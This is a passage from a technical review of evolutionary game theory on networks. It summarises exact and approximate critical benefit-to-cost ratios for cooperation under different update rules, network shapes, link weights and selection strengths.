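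(b/c)* = [N(k + ℓ)(k + 2ℓ) − 2(k + ℓ)²] / [N(k + kℓ + 2ℓ²) − 2(k + ℓ)²]

With 100 players, six neighbours each and ℓ = 1, the critical ratio is 4.2. But when ℓ = 1, a player chooses among itself and its neighbours with equal weights. This is exactly imitation updating, which has a critical ratio of 9.1.

The difference arises because the self-link in Zeng and colleagues' model also counts when players collect their payoffs, so a cooperator receives part of the benefit it provides. With six neighbours and ℓ = 1, it gets back one seventh. Per link, a cooperator has a net loss of c − b/7 and gives its neighbours 6b/7. The ratio of the neighbours' gain to the cooperator's loss exceeds 9.1 exactly when b/c exceeds 4.2.

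The two results therefore agree. Holding on to one's strategy still harms cooperators, but getting back part of one's own benefit helps them more. If b/c is above 7 in this example, a cooperator gets back more than c, so there is no longer a dilemma. As ℓ grows large, players play almost only with themselves and the critical ratio approaches 1.

On a ring, where each player has two neighbours, a weak self-link raises the critical ratio slightly, from 2 to about 2.15 in a large population. The ratio falls below 2 only when ℓ is above 1. Self-links make the most difference on dense networks. If 50 players have 30 neighbours each, no positive ratio is enough under ordinary death–birth updating, but a self-link weight of about 0.22 is sufficient to make the critical ratio positive.

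Zeng and colleagues tested the formula on lattices with three, four and six neighbours, with two million simulation runs per data point. They tried four ways of making ℓ depend on k, and all of them lowered the critical ratio. Setting ℓ = ln k lowered it most, from 6.7 to 3.3 on the lattice with six neighbours. With ℓ = e^(−k), the self-link is so weak that the ratio hardly changes. One drawback they note is that self-links make players slower to change, so the population takes longer to reach a uniform state.

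### Players who care how their neighbours are doing

In *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a player's fitness depends on its neighbours' payoffs as well as its own. The update rule is death–birth, and fitness is exp[β(u + λv)], where u is the player's own payoff, v is the average payoff of its neighbours, and λ is the weight on that average. A positive λ represents what psychologists call assimilation, in which people feel lifted by the success of those around them, while a negative λ represents contrast, which includes envy. At λ = 0 the model is ordinary death–birth updating.

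On a large regular network without triangles, their formula reduces to

(b/c)* = (k + λ) / (1 + λ)

for λ above −1. With four neighbours, the critical ratio falls from 4 to 3 at λ = 0.5 and rises to 7 at λ = −0.5. It grows without limit as λ approaches −1, and at or below −1 selection never favours cooperation in a donation game.

The formula follows from comparing a cooperator and a defector who compete for the same place. The cooperator's own payoff is higher by b − kc on average, as before. Its neighbours also earn more than the defector's neighbours, by b − c on average, since it helps them and they tend to help one another. The updating player is a neighbour of both competitors, so its payoff cancels out. The cooperator's total advantage is

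b − kc + λ(b − c)

and this is positive when b/c exceeds the critical ratio. Since b − c is positive, any positive λ helps cooperators.

Triangles change the critical ratio when players weigh their own payoff, although they have no effect under ordinary death–birth updating. On the six-neighbour lattice, which has many triangles, the critical ratio at λ = 0.5 is 3.9, while without them it would be 4.3.

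Xiong and colleagues also let λ differ between players, drawing its values from distributions centred on zero. They did this on random regular networks and on small-world networks, in which a few random links shorten the distances between players. The critical ratio rose as the values varied more widely, so the average λ in a population does not determine the outcome.

They then searched by computer for the combination of weights that makes the critical ratio as low as possible. On seven networks, four of them from real social data, the ratio was between 4.6 and 15.2 before the search and between 0 and 0.34 after it. A critical ratio below 1 means that selection favours paying a cost even when the benefit is smaller than the cost, and a population in which everyone does this is worse off than one in which nobody does. They also caution that a lower critical ratio need not mean higher welfare,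 because their model leaves out the costs of watching and comparing. Most players give their neighbours' payoffs a small positive weight, but a minority have weights so large that the averages range from about 31 to 237. With weights this large, the formula for weak selection is reliable only if β is extremely small, because neighbours' payoffs affect fitness through β times λ.

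## Networks of any shape

The thresholds so far apply to networks in which all players have the same number of neighbours. In most social networks, a few people know hundreds of others and many know only a handful, so there is no single k to use in the death–birth rule b/c > k.

### Putting an average in place of k

The mean degree seems the natural substitute, but Konno (2010), in *A Condition for Cooperation in a Game on Complex Networks*, argued for a different average. Under death–birth updating, the rivals are neighbours of the player who updates, and a player with many links is more often someone's neighbour. Suppose half the players have 2 neighbours and half have 10. The mean degree is 6, but five out of six link ends belong to players with 10 neighbours, so the mean degree of a neighbour is 8.7. As on a regular network, a cooperator has one more cooperating neighbour than its rival,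 but it now pays c for 8.7 links on average. Konno's condition is

b/c > ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩

where ⟨k⟩ is the mean degree and ⟨k²⟩ is the mean of the squared degrees. Unevenness therefore raises the threshold. In a large random network, where any two players are equally likely to have a link, the threshold is the mean degree plus one. In an infinite scale-free network, where a few players have enormous numbers of links, no ratio is enough.

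Konno treats every neighbour as if it had the average degree, and assumes that a player's degree is independent of its neighbours' degrees. The estimate fitted simulations with 600 or 700 players well. However, the simulated scale-free networks were much less uneven than the ones for which Konno predicts that cooperation must fail.

Cassese (2018), in *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities*, considered large networks of communities with few links between them, where everyone in a community has the same degree. Cassese averaged Ohtsuki and Nowak's corrected payoffs over the communities and concluded that a ratio above the mean degree is sufficient.

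This result depends on how the averaging works. If half the players are in communities of degree 3 and half in communities of degree 9, Cassese's equation gives a threshold of 3.9, below the mean degree of 6. But strategies change faster in the communities of degree 9, and including this in the average raises the threshold to 6.8. The equation also uses one share of cooperators for the whole network, although weakly linked communities can come to have different shares.

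### Tracing strategies back

*Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) gives the exact critical ratio for any connected network under death–birth updating and weak selection. The links may have weights, which determine how often two players meet and how likely one is to copy the other. Players average their payoffs instead of adding them. On a regular network, averaging only rescales the selection strength, but on an uneven one it keeps players with many neighbours from having much larger gains and losses than everyone else.

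Allen and colleagues trace strategies back to a common source in a population where payoffs have no effect, as Chen did in the proof for regular networks. Each player copied its strategy from a neighbour, which had copied it from one of its own neighbours, and so on, so following the copies back in time gives a random walk through the network. If the walks from two players meet, the players must have the same strategy. The coalescence time τ(i, j) is the expected number of steps until the walks from players i and j meet.

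At each step, one of the two walkers, chosen at random, moves to a neighbour with a probability proportional to the link weight. For two different players this gives

τ(i, j) = 1 + ½ × (average of τ(m, j) over i's neighbours m) + ½ × (average of τ(i, m) over j's neighbours m)

and τ(i, i) = 0. There is one such equation for each pair of players, and together they determine all the coalescence times.

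Coalescence times also measure how long two players have different strategies. Suppose one cooperator starts at a random position among defectors. Until the walks traced back from i and j meet, they lead to two different players, and the chance that one of these is the original cooperator is 2/N. In each update, one of the two walks moves with probability 2/N, so a meeting that takes τ(i, j) steps takes τ(i, j)N/2 updates. Multiplying this number of updates by the 2/N chance that the walks lead to the original cooperator gives τ(i, j), the expected number of updates during which i and j have different strategies.

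Now let t_n be the average coalescence time between the two ends of an n-step random walk, which starts at a player chosen in proportion to its total link weight. If the population takes T updates on average to become uniform, the two ends are alike for T − t_n of them. Allen and colleagues compare a cooperator with a player two steps away, because these two compete to be copied:

| Time | Whom it compares with the cooperator | What it determines |
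|---|---|---|
| t₀ = 0 | The cooperator itself | The cooperator always pays the cost |
| t₁ | Its neighbour | How much benefit the cooperator receives |
| t₂ | Its rival, two steps away | How often the rival pays the cost |
| t₃ | A neighbour of the rival | How much benefit the rival receives |

The cooperator has the higher average payoff if

b(T − t₁) − cT > b(T − t₃) − c(T − t₂)

T cancels, which leaves b(t₃ − t₁) > c·t₂. If t₃ is larger than t₁, the critical ratio is

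(b/c)* = t₂/(t₃ − t₁)

Above this ratio, a single cooperator takes over with probability greater than 1/N and a single defector with probability less than 1/N, so full cooperation passes the fixation test for stability.

*Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks* (Meng and Masuda, 2023) lists the times for regular networks as t₁ = N − 1, t₂ = N − 2 and t₃ = N + N/k − 3. Putting these into the formula gives k(N − 2)/(N − 2k), the same critical ratio that Taylor, Day and Wild found by another method.

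### Four players in a line

The smallest network with a positive critical ratio is a line of four players, numbered 1 to 4. By symmetry only four coalescence times differ. For players 1 and 2, the walker at 1 moves half the time, and it can only go to 2, where the walkers meet. Otherwise the walker at 2 moves, and goes to 1 or 3 with equal probability. The walkers are therefore at 1 and 3 after one step with probability 1/4. The other pairs work the same way:

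- τ(1,2) = 1 + τ(1,3)/4
- τ(2,3) = 1 + τ(1,3)/2
- τ(1,4) = 1 + τ(1,3)
- τ(1,3) = 1 + τ(2,3)/2 + [τ(1,2) + τ(1,4)]/4

Substituting the first three equations into the last gives τ(1,3) = 2 + (9/16)·τ(1,3), so τ(1,3) = 32/7. The other values are τ(1,2) = 15/7, τ(2,3) = 23/7 and τ(1,4) = 39/7.

The next step is to average these over random walks, which start at each end of the line with probability 1/6 and at each middle player with probability 1/3.

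- A one-step walk follows an outer link two times in three and the middle link otherwise, so t₁ = (2/3)(15/7) + (1/3)(23/7) = 53/21.
- A two-step walk returns to its start two times in three and otherwise ends two places away, so t₂ = (1/3)(32/7) = 32/21.
- A three-step walk ends across an outer link with probability 1/2, across the middle link with probability 5/12 and at the far end of the line with probability 1/12, so t₃ = 61/21.

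The critical ratio is 32/(61 − 53) = 4. The mean degree is 1.5 and Konno's average is 1.7, so both estimates are far too low for such a small population.

### Stars

In a star, one player (the hub) is linked to all the others (the leaves), which have no links to each other. A random walk alternates between the hub and a leaf, so a one-step walk and a three-step walk both connect the hub with a random leaf. So t₃ = t₁, and the critical ratio is infinite.

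This follows from the update rule. A leaf has only one neighbour, so it copies the hub whatever the hub earns. When the hub updates, it chooses among leaves that all receive the same benefit from it, and the cooperating leaves earn c less than the defecting ones. So b never gives cooperators an advantage, however large it is.

Allen and colleagues found that a single link between the hubs of two such stars makes cooperation possible. If each star has n leaves, the critical ratio is

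(n + 1)²(10n² + 17n + 5) / [n(4n³ + 12n² + 11n + 5)]

With one leaf per star, the network is the line of four players and the formula gives 4. With ten leaves per star the critical ratio is about 2.7, and it approaches 5/2 as the stars grow.

To see what the link does, suppose everyone in one large star cooperates and everyone in the other defects. When the defecting hub updates, it chooses among its own leaves, who earn 0, and the cooperating hub, which earns almost b − c. When the cooperating hub updates, it chooses among its own leaves, who earn b − c, and the defecting hub, which earns almost 0. The cooperators earn more in both cases whenever b > c. They are still at a disadvantage inside a star while its leaves include both cooperators and defectors, so the critical ratio is above 1.

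The averages predict the critical ratio poorly here. For two joined stars with 100 leaves each, the mean degree is 1.99 and the mean degree of a neighbour is 51, while the exact critical ratio is 2.52. Konno's assumption fails badly because every player with one link is attached to a player with many.

Other small changes to the star also work. Joining two large stars with a leaf-to-leaf link gives a critical ratio of 2.8, and joining them with a leaf-to-hub link gives 3. Linking the hubs of many large stars to one another lowers the ratio to 3/2, below the mean degree of 2. Linking the leaves of a single large star in pairs gives 8. *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation* (2018) develops the idea of joining networks that can't support cooperation on their own.

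On uneven networks, a fixation probability is an average over starting positions that can give a newcomer very different chances of taking over. Without selection, a newcomer's chance is proportional to the total weight of its links. In a single star, a newcomer at the hub has a one in two chance, however many leaves there are. In two large joined stars, a newcomer at either hub has a chance of about one in four. Weak selection changes these chances only slightly, so full cooperation can pass the test on average and still be very vulnerable to a defector at a hub.

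### Negative ratios and random networks

If t₃ is smaller than t₁, the critical ratio is negative and no positive benefit-to-cost ratio is enough for selection to favour cooperation. The rival's neighbours are then more like the cooperator than the cooperator's own neighbours are, so a larger benefit helps the rival more than the cooperator. Selection can instead favour spite, if the harm is large enough relative to the cost. Allen and colleagues prove that with three or more players the critical ratio, whether positive or negative, always has an absolute value greater than 1.

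Of the six connected networks of four players with equal link weights, the line has a positive critical ratio, the star and the ring have infinite ratios, and the other three have negative ratios. Of the 853 such networks of seven players, 400 have positive ratios.

Allen and colleagues also computed the critical ratio for 1.3 million larger networks, with 100 to 150 players, generated by ten different random procedures. The ratio was positive for 71% of them, and in all of these it was higher than the mean degree. Konno's average was a reasonable approximation for many networks, but networks with the same average had widely varying ratios. Even the full list of degrees doesn't determine the ratio, since some six-player networks have identical lists but different ratios.

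The formula is exact only in the limit of weak selection. In simulations with 100 players and half a million runs per setting, the formula was still accurate when cooperating lowered a player's fitness by 2.5%, a reduction that biologists have measured for a cooperative behaviour in yeast.

### How large a network the method can handle

A network of N players has N(N − 1)/2 coalescence times. The work of solving for them by ordinary elimination grows with the sixth power of N, so doubling the population multiplies it by 64. Allen and colleagues solved the equations with a faster approximate method that uses their special form. On a 2011 laptop, it took 12 seconds for 1,000 players with four neighbours on average, and two minutes for 2,000.

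They ran the largest cases on a computing cluster:

| Network | Players | Mean degree | Critical ratio | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family, friends and co-workers in the Framingham Heart Study | 5,253 | 6.5 | 7.96 | 3.5 hours |
| Facebook contacts | 4,039 | 43.7 | 48.5 | 25 minutes |
| Co-authors in one field of physics | 4,159 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 23 hours |

The Framingham network requires about 13.8 million coalescence times. The running time also depends on the network's shape. Allen and colleagues suspect that the co-author network took so long because its equations are numerically delicate.

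Improving a network this way takes a lot of computation, because each possible change needs a new solution. Meng and Masuda derived an approximation for the effect of changing one link. They found that removing a link usually lowers the critical ratio, and their approximation identifies the best link to remove fairly well. Adding a link tends to raise the ratio, but the approximation predicts this effect poorly.

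Without weak selection, the problem is much harder. An exact calculation has to follow all 2^N possible arrangements of cooperators and defectors. No efficient general method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

### Close partners and effective degree

Weights can matter more than the number of links. Suppose everyone in a population of N plays with everyone else, but each player has one partner with whom the link has weight w, while all other links have weight 1. Allen and colleagues give the critical ratio

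(b/c)* = (w − 2 + N)²/[(w − 2)² − N]

With 100 players, w must be above 12 for any positive ratio to be enough. The critical ratio is 62 at w = 20, 4.1 at w = 100 and 1.2 at w = 1,000. Cooperators do better when a two-step walk has a high chance of returning to its start, meaning that the person you choose tends to choose you back.

For example, a network built from zebra sightings can support cooperation if it gives most weight to pairs that associate more often than chance would predict. If every pair ever seen together counts equally, the network is so dense that it behaves like a well-mixed population.

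A simpler formula holds for isothermal networks, in which every player's links have the same total weight. This happens, for example, when everyone spends the same total time with others, even if they divide it differently. A player's Simpson degree measures how widely it spreads its time among its neighbours. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of time spent with each neighbour. A player who divides its time equally among five neighbours has a Simpson degree of 5, while one who spends half its time with one neighbour and an eighth with each of four others has a Simpson degree of 3.2.

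*Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* proves that the network as a whole behaves like a regular network with an "effective degree", which is a weighted harmonic average of the Simpson degrees. Small Simpson degrees therefore have the most influence. Each player's weight is the expected time until two random walks that start from that player meet again. On a large network, death–birth updating favours cooperation if b/c exceeds the effective degree.

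A population in which a few members have very many neighbours can therefore still support cooperation. One example is a population of two equally large groups joined by very weak links. In one group, the players stand in a ring with two neighbours each, and in the other, everyone plays with everyone else. As the groups grow, the mean degree increases without limit, but the effective degree approaches 4, the harmonic mean of 2 and infinity.

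Whether this structure helps cooperators still depends on the update rule. The same condition applies if a random player reproduces and its neighbours with low payoffs are the most likely to be replaced. Isothermal networks do not help cooperators under birth–death updating or if selection acts on who dies in the whole population.

### Unequal contacts under birth–death updating

This left open whether birth–death updating could favour cooperation on a network whose players have unequal total weights. Chowdhury (2026), in *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks*, proved that it can on any network of at least six players that contains a path through all of them. Suitable weights bring the critical ratio on such a network as close to 1 as desired.

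The simplest example is a line of six players whose five links have the weights

Q, q, 1, q, Q

where Q is much larger than q and q is much larger than 1. Players average their payoffs, and a player who reproduces passes its strategy to a neighbour in proportion to the link weight. Take q = 10 and Q = 100. Player 3 passes its strategy to player 2 ten times out of eleven. But player 2 passes its own strategy to player 1 ten times out of eleven, so it seldom replaces player 3. Player 4 seldom does so either, since it mostly reproduces towards player 5.

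Players 3 and 4 are therefore hard to replace, and Chowdhury calls them pins. Their strategies spread outwards to the players behind them, so the line tends to split into two groups of three, with all the players in each group using the same strategy.

Suppose the left group cooperates and the right group defects, with b = 3 and c = 1. Player 3 meets player 2 in ten out of eleven encounters and earns 3 × 10/11 − 1 = 1.73. Player 4 meets the cooperating player 3 in only one encounter out of eleven and earns 0.27. The benefit that cooperators give their rivals prevents cooperation from succeeding on regular networks, but it is small here because players 3 and 4 rarely meet. As the weights become more unequal, the cooperating group's payoff approaches b − c and the defecting group's approaches 0, so the cooperating group has the advantage whenever b is larger than c.

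Smaller networks separate the two groups less well. The critical ratio can't fall below 7 on a line of five players, 3 on a ring of four, or 3/2 on a ring of five. These limits apply when the newcomer starts at a random position. Chowdhury also proves that a cooperator never has an advantage over a defector if b is at most c, for any weights and any selection strength that leaves every player some chance of reproducing.

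### The price of a low threshold

In a second paper, *The resource cost of cooperative invasion*, Chowdhury (2026) calculated how unequal the contacts in the line of six must be to favour cooperation at b/c = 1 + ε, where ε is small. The contrast, which is the largest weight divided by the smallest, must be at least about 656/ε² if newcomers appear at random positions, and at least about 4,050/ε³ if they arise through mutation in newborn offspring.

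The requirement is higher for newborn mutants because they rarely arise at the pins. A newborn always replaces someone, and the pins are seldom replaced, so a mutation usually arises in one of the other four positions, where the nearby pin's strategy soon overwrites it.

| Benefit-to-cost ratio | Least contrast, random position | Least contrast, newborn mutants |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 66,000 | 4 million |
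| 1.01 | 6.6 million | 4 billion |

A contrast of 66,000 means that if players 3 and 4 met once a year, players 1 and 2 would have to meet about 180 times a day. Much smaller contrasts are enough if the benefit is larger. Chowdhury gives an example of a six-player ring with a contrast of 51 in which a high enough benefit-to-cost ratio favours cooperation.

Takeovers are also slow when the threshold is low. The two groups compete only through the weak link in the middle, and successful copies across it are rare. Weakening this link relative to its neighbours brings the threshold closer to 1 but prolongs the contest. If newcomers appear at random positions, one in three lands on a pin and starts such a contest, which takes about 3q reproduction attempts. The other newcomers disappear quickly, so the average over all newcomers is about q attempts.

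At the least possible contrast, q is about 12/ε. For b/c = 1.1 that is 120 attempts, or 20 per player. By comparison, a neutral newcomer in a well-mixed population of six takes over or disappears after about 11 attempts on average. The network with the least contrast is not the fastest, because increasing the contrast allows a smaller q for the same threshold. However, the waiting time can't fall below about 6/ε, or 60 attempts in this example.

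Such a small advantage is also hard to observe. The difference between the two fixation probabilities is proportional to ε, so measuring it with a given relative precision takes a number of trials proportional to 1/ε². Each trial takes a time proportional to 1/ε, so the total time is proportional to 1/ε³, even when the contrast is some fixed factor above the minimum. When the contrast is closer to the minimum, the advantage is smaller and the total time is longer.

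### Several networks at once

People also meet in several settings, such as work and a sports club, and may behave differently in each. Researchers describe this as a multiplex network, in which the same players are linked in several layers. In *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex interaction networks*, Chen, Chen and Fu (2026) studied a model in which each layer corresponds to a trait, and players interact in that layer only with those who share their trait. Each player has a probability of cooperating for each layer. A player's payoffs from all layers add up to one fitness, and players can copy others anywhere in the population.

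Under weak selection, the conditions for cooperation nevertheless separate by layer. Each depends only on that layer's payoffs, the number of possible traits and the mutation rates. When the traits are independent, the critical ratio in a layer with r traits is, for very rare strategy mutations,

(b/c)* = (ν + 2)/(r − 1) + [r/(r − 1)]·(ν² + 3ν + 3)/[ν(ν + 2)]

where ν is the average number of trait mutations per N births. At ν = 1, the critical ratio is 7.7 with two traits, 2.9 with ten and 2.3 with an unlimited number. Trait mutations help because they found new groups, in which a cooperator's descendants meet mostly one another. If traits never changed, everyone would eventually share the same one, and the layer would be a well-mixed population.

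A trait in one layer can also restrict the trait in another. Only the number of traits still possible for a given player then matters, so adding traits that the restriction rules out doesn't help.

Chen and colleagues confirmed the formulas in simulations with weak selection. Under stronger selection, the summed payoffs affected the average level of cooperation even when traits were independent, so a layer no longer behaved as it would on its own.

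## When payoffs weigh heavily in each update

Except under copy-the-best, the thresholds for networks are derived in the limit of weak selection. These first-order results keep effects proportional to the selection strength β and drop those proportional to β² and higher powers, which matter once payoffs noticeably influence who copies whom.

In the lattice simulation by Wang and colleagues mentioned earlier, the population soon became uniform at β = 0.01 but kept a fluctuating mixture of both strategies at β = 0.1. The simulation used death–birth updating and Nowak and May's game with a temptation payoff of 1.7. A defector with four cooperating neighbours earns 6.8 in total, so its fitness is 1.07 at β = 0.01 and 1.97 at β = 0.1. A player who earns nothing has a fitness of 1.

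Weak-selection theory predicts which uniform state is more likely. Cooperation is favoured if σR + S > T + σP. In this game the left side is 1.67 and the right side is 1.7, so defection is narrowly favoured. At β = 0.1 this prediction is of little use, because the population reaches neither state in any reasonable time.

### What makes the general problem hard

Without weak selection, an exact calculation has to follow all 2^N arrangements of cooperators and defectors, about a million for 20 players and 10³⁰ for 100. McAvoy and Allen (2019), in *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection*, derived the first-order effect of selection on the fixation probability from any starting arrangement, for a broad class of models. With this result, the work needed to decide whether weak selection favours a strategy grows as a power of N instead of exponentially.

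For stronger selection, no such shortcut works on every network unless P = NP. Exact answers exist for a few simple networks, such as stars and rings. On a ring, the descendants of a single newcomer always form one unbroken stretch, so its length describes the whole population and there are only N + 1 states to follow.

### Exact thresholds on a ring

Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *Evolutionary games on cycles*, solved the ring for the case in which a player's fitness equals its payoff. Under death–birth updating, a defector at the boundary chooses between a cooperator who earns R + S and a defector who earns 2P. A cooperator at the boundary chooses between a defector who earns T + P and a cooperator who earns 2R. The boundary tends to move into the defectors' stretch if

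(R + S)/(R + S + 2P) > (T + P)/(2R + T + P)

which simplifies to R(R + S) > P(T + P). On a large ring, this is also the condition for a lone cooperator to do better than a neutral newcomer and a lone defector to do worse. The conditions for all three rules are:

| Rule | Fitness equals payoff | Weak selection |
|---|---|---|
| Death–birth | R(R + S) > P(T + P) | 3R + S > T + 3P |
| Imitation | (3R + S)(R + S) > (T + P)(T + 3P) | 5R + 3S > 3T + 5P |
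| Birth–death | R + S > T + P | R + S > T + P |

The donation game does not fit the middle column directly, because fitness cannot be negative and a cooperator among defectors loses c. Adding a constant a, larger than c, to every payoff solves this. The death–birth condition then becomes

(b − 2c)(2a + b − c) > 0

and the imitation condition becomes (b − 4c)(4a + 2b − 2c) > 0. The second factor is positive in both, so the critical ratios are 2 and 4 for every value of a, exactly as under weak selection. The birth–death condition reduces to −2c > 0, which is never true.

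In other games, the result depends on the strength of selection. In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 15, R = 8, P = 4 and S = 2, cooperation fails the weak-selection condition for death–birth updating because 26 is less than 27. When fitness equals payoff, cooperation succeeds because 80 is greater than 76.

*Optional games on cycles and complete graphs* (2014) gives fixation probabilities on rings at any selection strength. It shows that the condition for one strategy to be favoured depends on whether selection becomes weak before the population becomes large or the other way round. For the donation game with death–birth updating, however, both orders give a critical ratio of 2.

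### The same threshold, a different outcome

*Evolutionary games on cycles with strong selection* (Altrock, Traulsen and Nowak, 2017) uses exponential fitness, which stays positive without an added constant. Its formulas imply that, under death–birth updating, a long stretch of cooperators grows e^(β(b − 2c)) times as often as it shrinks, so the critical b/c ratio is 2 at every selection strength.

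Selection strength affects how well full cooperation is protected. On a ring of 100 players with b = 3 and c = 1, a lone defector has a 0.95% chance of taking over at β = 0.001, only slightly below the 1% chance of a neutral newcomer. At β = 1, the defector's chance is less than one in 10⁴⁰, while a lone cooperator has a 7.6% chance of taking over.

At very high β, a few defectors can survive even though they cannot take over. A lone defector among cooperators disappears with probability 1/3 and otherwise spreads to one neighbour. With b = 3 and c = 1, the two defectors then earn 3 each, the cooperators next to them earn 1, and the cooperators further away earn 4. A defector that updates copies the other defector (3) rather than the neighbouring cooperator (1). A cooperator next to the pair copies the cooperator on its other side (4) rather than the defector (3). The pair therefore neither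 grows nor vanishes. At β = 5, a defector in the pair becomes a cooperator in only about one in 22,000 of its updates, so full cooperation recovers very slowly from a single error.

Birth–death updating can also keep a pair of defectors from spreading for a long time. The cooperators far from the pair have the highest payoff and do nearly all the reproducing, but they only replace one another. For any finite β, the pair is still more likely to grow than to shrink. On a ring of ten players with b = 3, c = 1 and β = 10, the pair takes about 130,000 reproduction events to grow to three. Full cooperation is therefore unstable, as weak selection predicts, but it can last a very long time.

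Takeover by defectors is fast if b/c is below 2. Altrock and colleagues simulated a ring of ten players with b = 8, c = 5 and β = 10. When defectors took over, they needed an average of 17 updates under birth–death updating and 48 under death–birth updating. Death–birth updating is slower because it chooses the updating player at random, and most players are not at a boundary between cooperators and defectors.

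### Many clusters on a line

A ring that starts with a single newcomer has only one stretch of each strategy. Evilsizor and Lanchier (2015), in *Evolutionary games on the lattice*, instead studied infinite lattices on which both strategies are scattered at random at the start. They used death–birth updating, in which a player who dies is replaced by a copy of a neighbour, chosen with probability proportional to its payoff. A strategy "wins" if the probability that any given player uses it approaches 1 over time.

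On a line where each player has two neighbours, the speed at which cooperators advance depends on how many defectors separate them from the next cooperators. If there are at least three, the average speed of the boundary is

D₄ = (R + S)/(R + S + 2P) − (T + P)/(2R + T + P)

and if there are exactly two, it is

D₃ = (R + S)/(R + S + T + P) − (T + P)/(2R + T + P)

The subscripts give the distance to the next cooperator. Across a gap of two, the defector who competes with the boundary cooperator has a cooperator on its other side, so it earns T + P instead of 2P. Nearby cooperators thus make it harder for a cluster to expand. In a prisoner's dilemma, Evilsizor and Lanchier prove that cooperators win if

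D₃ + D₄ > 0

For the donation game with a constant a added, the total payoffs are proportional to 1 + π/(2a), where π is a player's payoff in the original game. A large a therefore corresponds to weak selection. Keeping only the terms of order 1/a gives

D₃ ≈ (b − 4c)/(8a) and D₄ ≈ (b − 2c)/(4a)

Their sum is (3b − 8c)/(8a), so cooperators win if b/c > 8/3. Solving the full inequality gives a b/c threshold between 2.66 and 2.69 for every a above c.

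The ratio is higher than 2 because the condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. The proof follows a stretch of cooperators with a growing or shrinking family of defectors on one side and an unknown arrangement on the other. It uses the speed D₄ on the first side. On the second, it uses the lowest possible speed, D₃, to be safe. That speed applies to a gap of two defectors, which does not last. If one of the defectors switches, the other is surrounded by cooperators and switches the next time it updates. If a cooperator at the edge switches instead, the gap widens and the higher speed applies.

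The corresponding result for defectors needs no such margin, because defectors advance most slowly when the stretches are long. They therefore win whenever D₄ is negative, which in the donation game means b/c < 2. When b/c is between 2 and about 8/3, cooperators advance at the boundaries between long stretches, but the theorem does not determine which strategy wins from a random start.

### Theorems for larger neighbourhoods

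The theorems leave more cases unresolved in two or more dimensions, or on a line with more than two neighbours. The exact results for weak selection come from tracing strategies back to a common source, a method that no longer works when payoffs have their full effect. Evilsizor and Lanchier instead compare the game with simpler processes whose outcome is known.

For a prisoner's dilemma in which each player has n neighbours, they show that defectors win if

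(n² − n − 1)(R − P) < T − S

In the donation game with eight neighbours, this means a benefit-to-cost ratio below 28/27, or about 1.04. The weak-selection threshold for cooperators is 8. Neither result covers ratios between these two values when payoffs have their full effect.

Cooperators win on any of these lattices if R is large enough, with the other payoffs fixed. A cooperator with at least one cooperating neighbour then earns so much that almost every neighbour that updates copies it. Cooperators win even if they start as a small minority, whereas in a well-mixed stag hunt they would have to start above the tipping point. The donation game never satisfies the condition in this form, because R is always smaller than T.

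Evilsizor and Lanchier also prove that both strategies can persist indefinitely if each earns very little against its own type and the neighbourhoods are large enough. Their explicit condition in two dimensions requires R and P to be more than 10³³ times smaller than S and T, even when S and T are equal. Simulations suggest that coexistence is possible in a much larger set of games, though a smaller one than in a well-mixed population. The lasting mixture in Wang and colleagues' simulation lies outside the proven cases.

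### Noisy copying on a square lattice

For pairwise comparison on lattices, most of the evidence comes from simulations. Szabó and Tőke (1998), in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, used Nowak and May's payoffs, with 1 for mutual cooperation, T for defecting against a cooperator and 0 otherwise. Each player plays its four neighbours and itself. A random player then compares its total payoff with that of a random neighbour and copies the neighbour with a probability given by the usual exponential formula. Szabó and Tőke use the noise K, the inverse of selection strength β, so K = 0.5 corresponds to β = 2.

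The lattices had between 200 and 1,000 players on each side. At β = 2, three outcomes were possible:

- If T was below 1.27, everyone ended up cooperating.
- If T was between 1.27 and 1.66, both strategies persisted.
- If T was above 1.66, everyone ended up defecting.

At β = 10, cooperators survived up to T = 1.85. This threshold cannot be converted into a benefit-to-cost ratio, because a player gains T − 1 by defecting against a cooperator but nothing by defecting against a defector.

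Noise removes the last defectors. A lone defector earns 4T, more than the 4 that each of its neighbours earns, and soon converts one of them. The two defectors then earn 3T each, while the cooperators next to them earn 4, so if T is below 4/3 one of the two usually switches back. The remaining defector may be in a different place from the original, so small groups of defectors wander across the lattice. When two groups meet they can merge. A lone defector also occasionally copies a cooperator who earns less, which at T = 1.2 happens in 17% of its comparisons when β = 2 and in 0.03% when β = 10. Full cooperation is stable if groups merge and vanish faster than they split.

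Near both thresholds, the rarer strategy disappears gradually, and its share is roughly proportional to the distance from the threshold raised to the power 0.6. This pattern also appears in directed percolation, a model of how something spreads through a medium in one direction and may die out.

### Why this is not the "never" of weak selection

Under weak selection, pairwise comparison never favours cooperation in the donation game on a regular network. Szabó and Tőke's result appears to contradict this, mostly because their players also play themselves. In the pair approximation, when nearly everyone cooperates, a defector with a cooperating neighbour has on average three cooperating neighbours out of four and earns 3T. The cooperator next to it earns 3 from its other neighbours and 1 from itself, so full cooperation is stable under weak selection if T < 4/3. Without self-play the cooperator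 earns only 3, and the condition becomes T < 1, which no prisoner's dilemma satisfies.

Full cooperation is also unstable in simulations without self-play. In the lecture notes *Spatial evolutionary games with imitation*, at β = 2.5, a few isolated defectors persist even at T = 0.95, where defecting against a cooperator no longer gives a higher payoff than cooperating. Stronger selection does, however, allow cooperators to survive alongside defectors. About half the players cooperate at T = 1.01, and scattered colonies of cooperators remain at T = 1.035.

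Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki (2005), in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, measured how the highest temptation at which cooperators survive depends on noise. On the square lattice without self-play, this threshold peaks at an intermediate selection strength, β ≈ 3, and falls to 1 as β goes to zero or infinity.

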